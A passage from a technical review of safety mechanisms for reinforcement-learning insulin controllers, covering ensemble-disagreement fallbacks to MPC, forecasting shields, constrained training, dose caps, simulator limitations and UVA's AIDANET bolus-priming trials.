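When MPC proposes 4 and both policies propose 8, the blend's variance is 0.5, half the variance of either proposal, even though one dose is twice the other. The blend's variance would therefore be a poor basis for an alarm.

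### Results on large meals

Lv and colleagues tested two versions of the hybrid, one fully trained on each patient and the other briefly adapted to a new patient. The table shows both versions' results on the large meals.

| Hybrid version | Meals | Below 70 mg/dL | Below 54 mg/dL | In range | Above 250 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Announced | 1.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 0.6% |
| Fully trained | Unannounced | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
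| Briefly adapted | Announced | 1.2% | 0.0% | 80.8% | 1.6% |
| Briefly adapted | Unannounced | 0.1% | 0.0% | 59.1% | 10.5% |

No run of either version of the hybrid failed. This matters most for the briefly adapted version with unannounced meals, because a fifth of runs failed when a similar learned policy controlled the pump alone. The hybrid also kept time below 70 mg/dL about as low as model predictive control did.

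Time in range was 3 to 4 percentage points higher under the fully trained hybrid than under MPC alone. It was higher by about 1 point or less under the adapted hybrid, and that difference was not statistically significant when meals were announced. Falling back on MPC did not eliminate high glucose after large unannounced meals. Even under the fully trained hybrid, glucose was above 180 mg/dL 38% of the time.

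### Whether disagreement produced these results

Lv and colleagues conclude that the hybrid handles large meals well because it gives MPC more weight when the policies disagree. But they report only glucose outcomes, not the ensemble variance or the weight on MPC during those meals, so the hybrid may have done well for other reasons.

Lv and colleagues compared the hybrid with model predictive control (MPC) alone and with a single learned policy, but not with a fixed mixture or with the ensemble alone, so it is unknown how much responding to disagreement contributes. Any mixture with MPC reduces a learned policy's overdose when MPC proposes a smaller dose. If MPC proposes 4 units and a learned policy proposes 12, a fixed half-and-half mixture delivers 8 whether or not the policies disagree. Averaging several policies could also cancel out some of their individual errors.

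The fully trained hybrid doesn't seem to have relied almost entirely on MPC during the large unannounced meals. If it had, its time in range should have been close to MPC's 57.8%. It was 62.0%, also higher than the single learned policy's 60.3%. The learned doses probably still had considerable influence, and this was also the version in which the learned policy had done little harm on its own.

The adapted hybrid fits the explanation better. On familiar unannounced meals, it had 4.0 percentage points more time in range than MPC, but on large ones the advantage fell to 1.3 points, and its time above 250 mg/dL was almost the same as MPC's. These results are consistent with the policies disagreeing and MPC taking over. But a fixed mixture of the adapted policy and MPC would also have lost much of its advantage on large meals, because the adapted policy alone did worse than MPC on them.

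A direct test would be fairly easy. Lv and colleagues could record the ensemble variance during 60 g and 100 g meals and check whether it rises before the policies start to overdose. They could then rerun the large meals with the weight on MPC fixed at its average from the ordinary meals. If time below 70 mg/dL stayed near zero, the patient's protection would not depend on disagreement between the policies.

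### Whether ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with its training data. It detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members happen to disagree about them. If the members have learned very similar solutions, they will agree closely even when their shared answer is wrong.

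The closest test of HyCPAP's method comes from Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained simulated robots to walk or swim, then changed gravity, friction or the size of the robots' bodies, and measured whether the policies disagreed more. With Masksembles, disagreement detected these changes with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on the four tasks. Dropout scored between 0.37 and 0.68, and on two tasks it did worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. Separate networks sometimes detected the changes well, but they learned the tasks too badly to be useful as controllers. Robots using Masksembles earned 6% to 21% less reward than those using an ordinary policy.

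These scores suggest HyCPAP's disagreement gives some information about unfamiliar meals but misses many of them. The comparison is imperfect because Bykovets and colleagues used an algorithm that learns only from its latest experience, while soft actor-critic also learns from older experience. They suspect this difference explains why separate networks did so badly.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine. One detector measured disagreement within an ensemble of models that predict the lander's next state instead of choosing actions. Its average AUROC was 0.72. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal time steps would also have flagged 64% of the normal ones. At the ensemble's standard threshold, the first alarm came on average 132 steps after the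 fault began, out of a possible 334.

At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones in a system meant to detect rare events. If one meal in 100 were dangerously large and the same rates applied to meals, 1,000 meals would include about 10 dangerous ones and 634 false alarms. But a false alarm does little harm in HyCPAP, because it only moves the dose towards MPC. Even if the fully trained hybrid fell back on MPC for every ordinary unannounced meal, it would lose only about 6 percentage points of time in range and add no time below 70 mg/dL. A missed overdose is much worse, so there is good reason to choose a low MPC variance.

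In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) report a more troubling result from tests of three networks that predict what happens when a robot pushes a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement among the networks fell by 23%. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

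This happened because all three networks did not use the block's previous motion, which was the only sign that the floor had changed. Training did not require them to use it, because the block moved only while the robot was pushing it. Khan and Šiljak argue that making the networks more diverse would not help if none of them used this information.

Disagreement is better suited to detecting large meals than to detecting a slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak distinguish unfamiliar inputs, which can make an ensemble disagree, from changes in what follows familiar inputs, which may not. Disagreement is therefore more likely to reveal a fast-absorbing 150 g meal than a change in the patient's insulin sensitivity, because the meal makes the inputs unfamiliar and the change in sensitivity may not.

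However, disagreement may rise only slightly even when the inputs are unfamiliar. When Khan and Šiljak gave the networks unfamiliar sequences of robot movements, the prediction error rose to 2.6 times normal after ten steps, but disagreement rose to only 1.2 times normal. A large meal that the gut absorbs slowly can also look like an ordinary one at first, so the policies may largely agree on the early doses.

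### Uncertainty in other insulin controllers

The imitation-learning study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to such a test with an insulin policy. They used dropout to draw 47 possible doses for each situation and measured the spread relative to the average dose. The spread was significantly wider for a group of new patients than for the training patient, but not when the training patient's own body varied over time. Chen and colleagues also tested the policy on a changed diet but did not report the spread, so their results don't show whether unfamiliar meals increase the uncertainty.

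Their controller ranks the 47 doses and picks one according to where glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with no MPC to fall back on in use. At 92 mg/dL, a fifth of the way up, it picks the tenth-smallest dose, and at 169 mg/dL the fifth-largest. A wider spread among the doses therefore leads to a smaller dose when glucose is low and a larger one when it is high.

Chen and colleagues consider the larger dose safe because glucose is then far from the hypoglycaemic range, but this reasoning is doubtful after a very large meal. Glucose will stay high for a long time, so greater uncertainty would lead to more insulin and could add to a late overdose. The rule worked well in their tests, but the policy knew the meals' carbohydrate content in advance. HyCPAP's rule seems safer here because disagreement moves the dose towards MPC whether glucose is high or low.

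TSODE, a later controller from *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025), uses uncertainty in the glucose forecast instead of in the dose. It combines a learned policy with a neural network that forecasts a range of glucose levels, and it scales down or rejects doses that look risky given the forecast's calibrated uncertainty. This could catch an overdose on which several policies agree. But the calibration relies on past forecast errors, and errors on ordinary meals may poorly predict errors on a very large one.

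Some recent learned controllers have no such mechanism yet. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* lists uncertainty-aware control as future work, and its controller relies on fixed safety rules.

### Switching completely, and what the controller switches to

A controller can also switch to the fallback completely instead of blending. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for electricity grids. When the learned controller's uncertainty passes a threshold, an optimiser with an explicit model of the grid takes over. The researchers set the threshold so that the optimiser takes over in a chosen share of the dangerous states in a calibration set.

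In the earlier example, a switch would deliver 4 units when the policies proposed 5 and 11, compared with 4.4 from the blend. But if both policies wrongly proposed 12, the uncertainty would stay low and the switch would deliver all 12 units, while the blend would deliver 8. The gradual blend therefore gives some protection against shared mistakes that the switch doesn't. The switch's threshold also has to be set using examples of dangerous situations. For insulin, a developer would have to simulate very large meals, and could then use the same meals to train the policy.

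The patient depends on the quality of the fallback controller's model. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) compared two model-based glucose controllers in 100 simulated runs. The controller that relied on a single model of the patient let glucose leave the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL in 44 runs. The other planned each dose using many plausible models and kept glucose in range in every run. In the illustrated run, this second controller increased insulin before a 7 pm meal, so it evidently had advance information about the meal. The result shows how much a poor model of the body can matter, but not how either controller would handle an unannounced meal.

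When disagreement is high, the pump could also prompt the user for help, an option that Bykovets and colleagues suggest for learned controllers in general. The user would enter whether they had just eaten and how many grams of carbohydrate the meal contained. Neither MPC nor the learned policies can read the amount of carbohydrate from the sensor. But if the pump raised false alarms as often as the ensemble did in the lunar-lander tests, many users would probably start to ignore the prompts.

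## The case for checking every dose before it is delivered

A fallback that responds to disagreement does little when all the policies propose the same wrong dose. Some researchers therefore forecast what the dose would do to the patient's glucose, regardless of how confident the policy is. If the forecast looks dangerous, a separate program cuts the dose or makes the controller less likely to choose it. The forecast doesn't depend on how many networks agree on the dose, so this check could catch mistakes that HyCPAP would miss.

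Researchers usually call such a program a shield. It works with almost any policy, and the policy needs no retraining. Its weakness is that it relies on a forecast. Predicting glucose after a meal is hard for many of the same reasons that choosing a dose is, and a bad forecast can lead the shield to allow a dangerous dose or block a necessary one.

### Safety limits during training

Developers can also build safety into the training itself. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost, such as time in low glucose, alongside the reward. The policy has to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays at or below a limit d. Many algorithms combine the two in one score:

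L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

Here J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected cost, and λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program measures the cost and updates the weight, using a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

If the limit on time in low glucose is 5% and the policy produces 8%, the penalty weight λ goes up and low glucose counts for more in the next round. Once the policy is under the limit, λ comes down again. The developer can choose a clinically sensible limit without having to guess the size of the penalty.

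Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues applied this method to insulin in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*. They allowed glucose to be below 90 mg/dL for up to 5% of the time and above 140 mg/dL for up to 20%, and added a limit on insulin on board that was stricter at night. In a three-day simulation of one adult, the constrained policy spent no time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 6.4% for the same learning algorithm without limits. But glucose was above 140 mg/dL for 45% of the time, more than twice the limit. Across ten adults, glucose was below 90 mg/dL for an average of 7.5% of the time, exceeding the 5% limit. So the constraints made the policy safer, but it still exceeded the limits, even on fairly ordinary meals.

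Baldisseri and colleagues also trained a policy with a limit on each step. A barrier function measures the distance to danger, here glucose minus 90 mg/dL, and training penalises any step that reduces this distance by more than a set fraction. If the fraction is 10%, glucose at 110 mg/dL can fall by up to 2 mg/dL in one step without penalty. This policy also kept the adult above 70 mg/dL throughout. However, the rule covers only the next one-minute step, while a dose of insulin takes an hour or two to reach its peak effect.

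Both kinds of limit shape the policy during training but give the developer little information about how it would behave under other conditions. The expected cost is an average over the simulated patients and meals, so λ isn't adjusted for what the policy would do after a meal that never occurs in the simulator. Meals in these simulations varied by up to 20 g from their usual size, and a policy could satisfy every limit during training and still give too much insulin after a meal 80 g larger than usual.

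### Eight constrained algorithms on new patients

Kwon and colleagues measured how well training limits carry over to new patients. For each of eight constrained algorithms, they trained nine policies, one for every combination of three age groups and three treatments: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each policy trained on a single virtual patient for five million five-minute steps, or about 48 years of simulated time. They then tested each policy on nine other patients for a week at a time.

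On their training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the safety targets of glucose in range more than 80% of the time and an average Kovatchev risk index below 5. Their time in range was 83% to 89%. On new patients, it fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, and all seven missed both targets. The eighth algorithm, projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), kept glucose in range only 37% of the time on its training patients, so its failure had little to do with the change of patient.

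Training on one patient makes this a harsh test, and a policy trained on many different patients, like DPARC, would probably lose less. The experiment also changed the patients but not the meals, and the policy receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal in advance, so the experiment can't show how much a constrained policy would lose after an unexpectedly large dinner. But the limits failed because they covered only the training conditions, and that problem applies to new meals as much as to new patients.

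### How the shield chooses between doses

The policies in this system recommend a bolus, some carbohydrate or both, in a fixed set of sizes. Before a recommendation goes out, the shield pairs each of the policy's most probable bolus sizes with every carbohydrate size. For each pair, a forecaster predicts glucose over the next two hours. The shield penalises the pair if the lowest predicted value is below 80 mg/dL or the highest is above a threshold somewhat under 180 mg/dL.

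The forecaster has to adjust to a patient whose data it did not train on. It contains several networks that each produce a different pattern of glucose change. Without retraining, it uses least squares to find the weighted mix of patterns that best fits stretches of the new patient's readings. This personal mix reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with a standard mix for the patient's type of diabetes, so it probably misses much of what makes a patient different.

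The shield uses its forecasts only when current glucose is at least 80 mg/dL. Below 60, it penalises every bolus and strongly favours 15 g of rescue carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80, Kwon and colleagues leave the decision to the policy, because small forecast errors near the threshold had made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue carbohydrate.

Their simulator limits the danger of this gap by rejecting any bolus when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL and requiring an hour between boluses. A pump that doses every five minutes without such rules would need some other protection there.

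The shield applies a finite penalty by subtracting 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 99% and a safe one 1%. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of the dangerous bolus by about 148, but its probability is still 40%. Subtracting 10 lowers the probability to about 0.4%. The researchers chose the penalty for each algorithm from its results on validation data.

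If every pair fails the check, they all get the same penalty, so the check does not favor the least dangerous one. Bolus sizes that the policy rated too improbable to check get no forecast penalty, so they become relatively more likely. An absolute block would remove the 40% problem, but after a big meal every option may break the upper threshold for a while, which would leave the shield with nothing to recommend.

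### What the safety theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the glucose forecast for a dose is never more than ε too high over the next two hours. They prove that if the shield's lower threshold is 70 + ε, glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL for the two hours after a permitted dose with probability at least 1 − α.

With a threshold of 80 mg/dL, ε is 10 mg/dL. A dose is permitted only if forecast glucose never falls below 80, so if the forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose never falls below 70. The same argument works in reverse for high glucose.

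The theorem is sound, but it leaves open how large α is. The researchers justify the margin as about twice the forecaster's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL in their main accuracy test. In another test, on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. These averages include underestimates, which don't cause this problem, but with errors this large, many forecasts are probably more than 10 mg/dL too high. A margin of twice the average error would put the threshold for children at 130 mg/dL, and the shield would penalise many doses that children need.

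The assumption also has to hold in each situation, not just on average. Suppose a forecaster's error stays within the margin for 95% of doses, but the other 5% all follow one unusual kind of meal. Then α is 5% overall, but the check gives almost no protection after that kind of meal.

The guarantee is also limited in scope. It covers two hours, while a bolus can act for about four. It applies to one dose at a time, so the risk adds up over a day. If each of eight boluses carried an independent 1% chance of a low, the chance of at least one low would be about 8%. And because the penalties are finite, the controller can still deliver a dose that failed the check, and the theorem doesn't apply to those doses.

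### What the shield gained, and where it failed

The shield still helped in simulation, which suggests that an imperfect forecast can be useful. The largest gain in time in range was 14.2 percentage points, for a policy treating type 2 diabetes with a pump. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and the other two lost slightly. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable with three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues think rescue carbohydrate caused this by raising glucose suddenly.

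The shield only adjusts the policy's own probabilities, so it can't turn a bad policy into a good one. For example, adding the shield to PCPO in type 1 diabetes left time in range at about 35%.

Commercial pumps already offer a fixed safety rule called low-glucose suspension, which stops insulin when the sensor reading falls below a set level. It doesn't use a forecast, so forecast errors can't affect it, but insulin already delivered keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops. Kwon and colleagues built a rule-based shield around this idea. It blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling, and below 70 it also forces 15 g of carbohydrate. Above 250, it forces a correction bolus if less than 2 units of earlier bolus insulin are still active.

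The table compares the two shields on new patients with type 1 diabetes for two of the better algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a constrained version of PPO called PPO-Lag.

| Algorithm | Protection | In range | Events below 70 mg/dL | Events above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Forecasting shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
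| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | Forecasting shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules reduced time in range for six of the eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. The researchers attribute this to a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, glucose falls too low, the rules force the patient to eat, and glucose shoots up again. The limit of 2 units of active insulin is the same for every patient, although the virtual patients weigh between 24 and 111 kg.

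However, the fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting shield for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes. The comparison is also a little unfair to ordinary pump suspension, which neither forces corrections nor makes anyone eat. A rule that only stopped insulin might keep some of the protection with smaller glucose swings, but the study did not test one.

The forecasting shield also has practical drawbacks. It intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions and made the simulations take 33 to 41 times as long, although a controller that decides every five minutes may have enough time for the extra computation. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still added 2 to 5 percentage points of time in range. The researchers reported the best of four penalty sizes for this test, so the real benefit may be smaller.

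### Other ways to limit a dose

The simplest alternative needs no forecast. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, describe a "dual safety mechanism". During training, the reward is half its usual value when glucose is outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, and zero when it is below 50. In use, the program multiplies every dose the policy proposes by

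(g / 112.5) × (g / g_previous)²

where g is the latest glucose reading in mg/dL and g_previous is the one before it. At 90 mg/dL, down from 95, the factor is 0.72, so the pump delivers about three quarters of the proposed dose. Below 80 mg/dL the factor is zero, and the program also lowers doses at night.

Huang and colleagues use this formula as a backup to a forecast. Their controller trains a glucose forecaster while the policy is learning. Once the forecaster's typical error drops below 15 mg/dL, the controller simulates 30 dose sequences over the next half-hour and discards any that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL. (Another passage in the paper gives the limits as 70 and 250 mg/dL.) It then delivers the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remain, it multiplies the policy's dose by the factor above, gives smaller doses at night, and stops insulin completely when glucose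 is below 54 mg/dL.

The TSODE controller, from *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, searches for the largest dose that passes a safety check. To pass, a weighted average of predicted glucose over 30 minutes must stay above one limit, and its rate of fall must stay within another. If a 3-unit bolus fails, the controller tries 1.5 units, then more if that passes or less if it fails, and so on. If no dose passes, it gives none.

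TSODE uses past forecast errors to set its safety margin, a method called conformal calibration, which is more careful than using a fixed margin of 10 mg/dL. For example, if 95% of past forecasts were less than 18 mg/dL too high, a forecast would have to be at least 18 mg/dL above the limit to pass at the 95% level.

A half-hour forecast is very short for either controller, because most of a dose's effect comes after the forecast ends. A check based on it can stop a bolus when glucose is already falling, but it will often allow one that causes a low two hours later.

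Zhang and colleagues put a fixed cap after their planner instead. The cap limits the size of each dose and how much it can differ from the last one, and it replaces any dose outside those limits with the nearest allowed value. It is easy to audit because anyone can reproduce each correction from the proposed dose and the limits. But as written, the limit on changes applies to decreases as well as increases. If the pump is delivering 1 unit per cycle and the limit is 0.2 units, it needs five cycles, or 25 minutes, to reach zero.

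In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the cap changed every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.7 units every five minutes. Those changes add up to about 480 units a day, nearly ten times what the adult in the earlier examples uses. If most of them were reductions, the planner was proposing far too much insulin, and the doses delivered depended heavily on the cap. A cap like this also can't make a poor policy safe. When a reinforcement-learning policy trained with the TD3 algorithm ran behind the same cap, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 34.7% of the time.

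### When glucose is high and rising

After a very large meal, glucose is high and rising for a long time, and several of these checks are weakest then. TSODE skips its forecast check in this state, so its limits on insulin on board have to prevent the overlapping corrections that cause low glucose later.

The formula from Zhao and colleagues multiplies the dose by 2.4 when glucose has risen from 240 to 250 mg/dL. At 300 mg/dL it still multiplies the dose by 2.5, even if glucose has started to fall from 310, because it has no term for insulin on board. A policy trained with this multiplier could learn to allow for it on ordinary meals, but after an unfamiliar meal the formula would multiply whatever dose the policy got wrong.

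The controller from Huang and colleagues could end up relying on the same factor. If it treats forecasts above 250 mg/dL as unsafe, a large meal could put every simulated sequence over the limit, because no dose can lower glucose much in half an hour. The safety rule would then take over and more than double the policy's dose.

The reason for these choices is that a patient whose glucose is 250 mg/dL and climbing usually does need more insulin, and a check that blocked it would cause hours of high glucose. But corrections given at this stage are also the most likely to overlap. A limit on total active insulin, adjusted to the patient and the known carbohydrate, would address that danger more directly than a rule based on glucose and its trend.

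### What the tests covered

The table shows how the four designs performed, but the numbers can't be used to rank them because the patients, the meals and the information available to the controllers differ.

| Design | Length of forecast | Meals in the tests | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Adults 290–400 g a day, each meal varied by ±20% | 0.75% (median) |
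| Huang and colleagues | 30 minutes | 40, 80 and 60 g | 1.6% in adults |
| TSODE | 30 minutes | 50, 70, 15 and 60 g | 8.8% in adults |
| Zhang and colleagues | One hour for the planner, none for the cap | Standard schedule, plus unannounced meals of 30, 60 and 90 g | 3.8%, rising to 6.9% with the 90 g meal |

The result from Zhao and colleagues is the most encouraging for large meals. In their schedule, lunch supplies 30% of an adult's carbohydrate, so the biggest lunches could reach about 144 g, and they were unannounced. No virtual patient spent more than 2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and the researchers recorded no glucose below 50 mg/dL. But the policies apparently trained on the same sort of meals, so familiarity may explain the result more than the safety factor does. The test also covered only ten days for each of 30 patients, which is probably too few to reveal failures as rare as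 those Fox and colleagues found.

In Huang and colleagues' study, the limiter raised adults' time in range from 70.0% to 72.5%, but time below 70 mg/dL also rose, from 1.4% to 1.6%. The improvement therefore came from less high glucose. In children, time in range reached 55%, compared with 66% from standard treatment with announced meals, although time below 70 mg/dL was lower, at 3.2% compared with 8.0%.

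They also varied portion sizes by 20% to 30% in one adult, which could raise the 80 g lunch to 104 g, and time in range stayed above 70%. This is the closest any of the four comes to testing larger portions than usual, but one patient is very little evidence. In a related test with random snacks, the paper reports that time below range fell from 26.2% to 20.6%. These figures are almost certainly time above range, because each one plus the corresponding time in range comes to nearly 100%.

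Under TSODE, glucose was below 70 mg/dL 8.8% of the time, or more than two hours a day, with ordinary meals on a fixed schedule and carbohydrate estimates available. This looks good in the paper mainly because the figure was 21.8% under the PID controller used for comparison. The abstract gives TSODE's time in range as 87.9%, but the average in the results table is 83.75%.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence for judging doses by their possible harm. Their planner simulates each dose sequence under many disturbances, such as sensor noise and missed readings, and can score it by the average of the worst 20% of outcomes. Compared with planning for the average outcome, adding this score and a penalty for uncertain forecasts reduced time below 70 mg/dL by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.4 points in the worst-affected patients. Time in range also rose by 2.8 points, despite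 the extra caution.

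## The case for a small learned part inside a conventional controller

With a shield, the learned policy still proposes every dose, and the shield has to catch each bad one. Some developers prefer to have a conventional controller manage insulin delivery and to train a network for only one limited job, such as choosing a first dose when a meal seems to have started. If the network makes an error on a meal unlike any in its training, its limited role caps the size of that error.

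Their main argument is that simulated tests can't establish how a policy will handle rare meals in people. A simulator can run millions of days, but it contains only the physiology and habits that its programmers wrote into it. Conventional controllers have been tested in the same simulators, but they also have a record in patients. Speakers at one 2026 conference presented data from over 200,000 users of automated systems, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Full Report* (2026). Al-Dhaleai and colleagues suggest that machine learning may be most useful in the near term for making proven control strategies more efficient, not for replacing them.

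However, most of those users were supposed to announce their meals, so that record is weaker evidence about how the same controllers handle large unannounced meals.

### What the simulator leaves out

The UVA/Padova simulator represents a meal as grams of carbohydrate, with no terms for fat or protein, so a pizza and a bowl of rice with the same carbohydrate produce the same glucose curve. In people, the curves differ, and the best timing and amount of extra insulin for fatty or protein-rich meals are still uncertain, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. Anyone adding fat to the simulator would therefore be partly guessing. The omission probably matters most for very large meals, many of which are also high in fat.

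The physiology of the virtual patients in the open-source version also stays the same from day to day. Real people's insulin needs change with exercise, illness and stress, and a child's glucose can peak at quite different times after identical breakfasts. Researchers can add such variation, as the DPARC preprint did for absorption, but they have to decide how much is realistic.

When meals are announced, errors in estimating carbohydrate matter too. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, review 11 randomised trials. In one, participants aged 10 to 17 misjudged a meal's carbohydrate by an average of 32%. If the adult from the earlier examples overestimated a 60 g meal by that much, the bolus would be 1.9 units too large, and glucose would settle at about 61 mg/dL instead of 130. For a 150 g meal, the excess would be 4.8 units, easily enough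 to cause a severe low. Adults may count better than children, but the 10% error that Emerson and colleagues gave their simulated patients looks optimistic.

The simulation is harsher than real life in one respect, because the simulated patients never eat sugar to treat low glucose. Fox and colleagues note that real people can, which would make such catastrophes more manageable, though not for someone who sleeps through a low-glucose alarm.

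Rescue sugar also makes trials in people harder to interpret. If participants treat their own lows, time below 70 mg/dL depends on both the controller's dosing and their corrections. An insulin overdose that someone corrected early may hardly show up in the results.

### A learned priming dose

The University of Virginia (UVA) is testing a learned component of this kind in AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork), an experimental system that connects a phone app to a commercial sensor and pump. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) reports that Marc Breton of UVA described the system's three modules at the conference. The first is a neural network in the control algorithm that uses recent glucose data to guide dosing. The second recognises glucose patterns that look like meals and delivers insulin for them, and the third adjusts dosing to the user's recent results.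 Breton said the system keeps the core safety protections of existing algorithms.

The meal module, called the bolus priming system, gives a dose of insulin when it detects a meal, before glucose gets very high. The rest of the controller then adjusts insulin as the meal goes on. Breton suggested that because injected insulin acts slowly, a controller may do better if it doses more aggressively at the start and slows down as glucose peaks.

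The original priming system uses only the last 30 minutes of data. UVA used reinforcement learning to train a new version, BPS_RL, which looks for patterns in the last three days of glucose and insulin data, according to the trial record on Syfrah (2024). A person who eats a big dinner every evening might therefore get a larger priming dose at that time than someone who usually has a snack.

Three days of data contain little information about an exceptional meal. If someone who usually eats 60 g at dinner has 150 g one evening, the module may well choose a dose for the usual dinner. That dose would be too small but not dangerous, and the main controller would have to supply the rest. It would be more dangerous to dose for a meal the person hasn't eaten, which might happen if stress raises glucose at dinnertime.

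Giving the learned part a narrow job limits the harm it can do, but a maximum dose would be a firmer limit. UVA's public descriptions of the trial don't specify a maximum priming dose, how soon the module can give another dose, or whether the main controller can block one, so it is hard to judge how tightly the system constrains the learned part.

Suppose a cap limits the module to 3 units per meal for the same adult, enough to cover about 30 g of carbohydrate. A 150 g dinner needs 15.1 units, so the priming dose alone could not be an overdose, however badly the network misjudged the dinner. If the module gave 3 units when there was no meal, glucose starting at 180 mg/dL would fall to 73 mg/dL. The main controller could offset a little over 1 of those 3 units by stopping basal insulin for two hours.

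This cap doesn't depend on a forecast, so it works even for meals that nobody has simulated. But it has to limit the module's total for the whole meal, because if the module could give another 3 units every time glucose kept rising, three doses would add up to 9 units. The main controller also has to count the priming dose as insulin on board, or its own corrections could overlap with it.

### The priming trials

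UVA registered a trial of BPS_RL in late 2024 and planned to enrol 16 adults. A computer simulation helped win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025). Participants first use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week. At a supervised site, they then spend 18 hours on ordinary AIDANET and 18 hours on the version with learned priming, in random order. Finally, they use the version with learned priming at home for a week with remote monitoring.

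The main outcome is time in range during the supervised sessions, which run from 6 pm to noon and include dinner and breakfast. The planned completion date was 31 July 2025, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026.

Even good results would be weak evidence about very large meals. The sessions with learned priming cover only 32 meals. The spread of the 301 labelled meals suggests that roughly one meal in 150 contains at least 150 g of carbohydrate. At that rate, there is an 81% chance that none of the 32 would be that large. The week at home would add about 336 meals, perhaps two of them that large. Sixteen people are enough to reveal a common problem with the priming dose but too few to reveal a rare one.

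A larger trial, AIDANET AI, should provide more evidence. According to its registry record, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, 50 adults are due to use the new system for four weeks, ordinary AIDANET for two weeks and a hybrid closed-loop system for two weeks. On the same assumption about meal sizes, the four weeks would include about 28 very large meals. Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the priming as based on learned meal patterns, but does not specify reinforcement learning. The trial is due to finish in April 2027, and no results have appeared yet.

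UVA is also working on a version for pumps people already use. In March 2026, it began a five-year project to develop ABX (Automated Bolus eXtension), software that would give mealtime insulin without users having to announce meals (UVA School of Medicine, *CDT Researcher Awarded Nearly $1 Million Grant to Advance AI-Driven Diabetes Technology*, 2026).

### A network that copies an established controller

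Another way to limit what a network learns is to train it to copy a controller that already works. UVA trained a network on about 4.5 million simulated days of its own MPC algorithm's operation, covering many kinds of patients and behaviour, and the network learned to give the same doses as the algorithm from the same inputs.

The researchers then compared the network with the original controller in 15 adults with type 1 diabetes, who used each for 20 hours at a hotel (UVA School of Medicine, *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, 2024). Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) gives the second figure as 87.25%, but the difference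 between the controllers is small either way. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.9% with the network and 1.8% with the original.

When the two controllers also ran side by side on the same inputs, their insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or about 0.7 units over a day. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate a dose and the original took 8.3, which makes the network easier to run on a small pump.

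This trial shows that a network can closely imitate MPC in ordinary conditions. A perfect copy would also have MPC's weaknesses, including any tendency to give too little insulin after a large unannounced meal. The network did not learn its own way of dosing by reinforcement learning, so the trial doesn't show that a policy trained that way is as safe as MPC. The trial is sometimes described as a test of an AI artificial pancreas, which is true but could mislead readers about how the network was trained.

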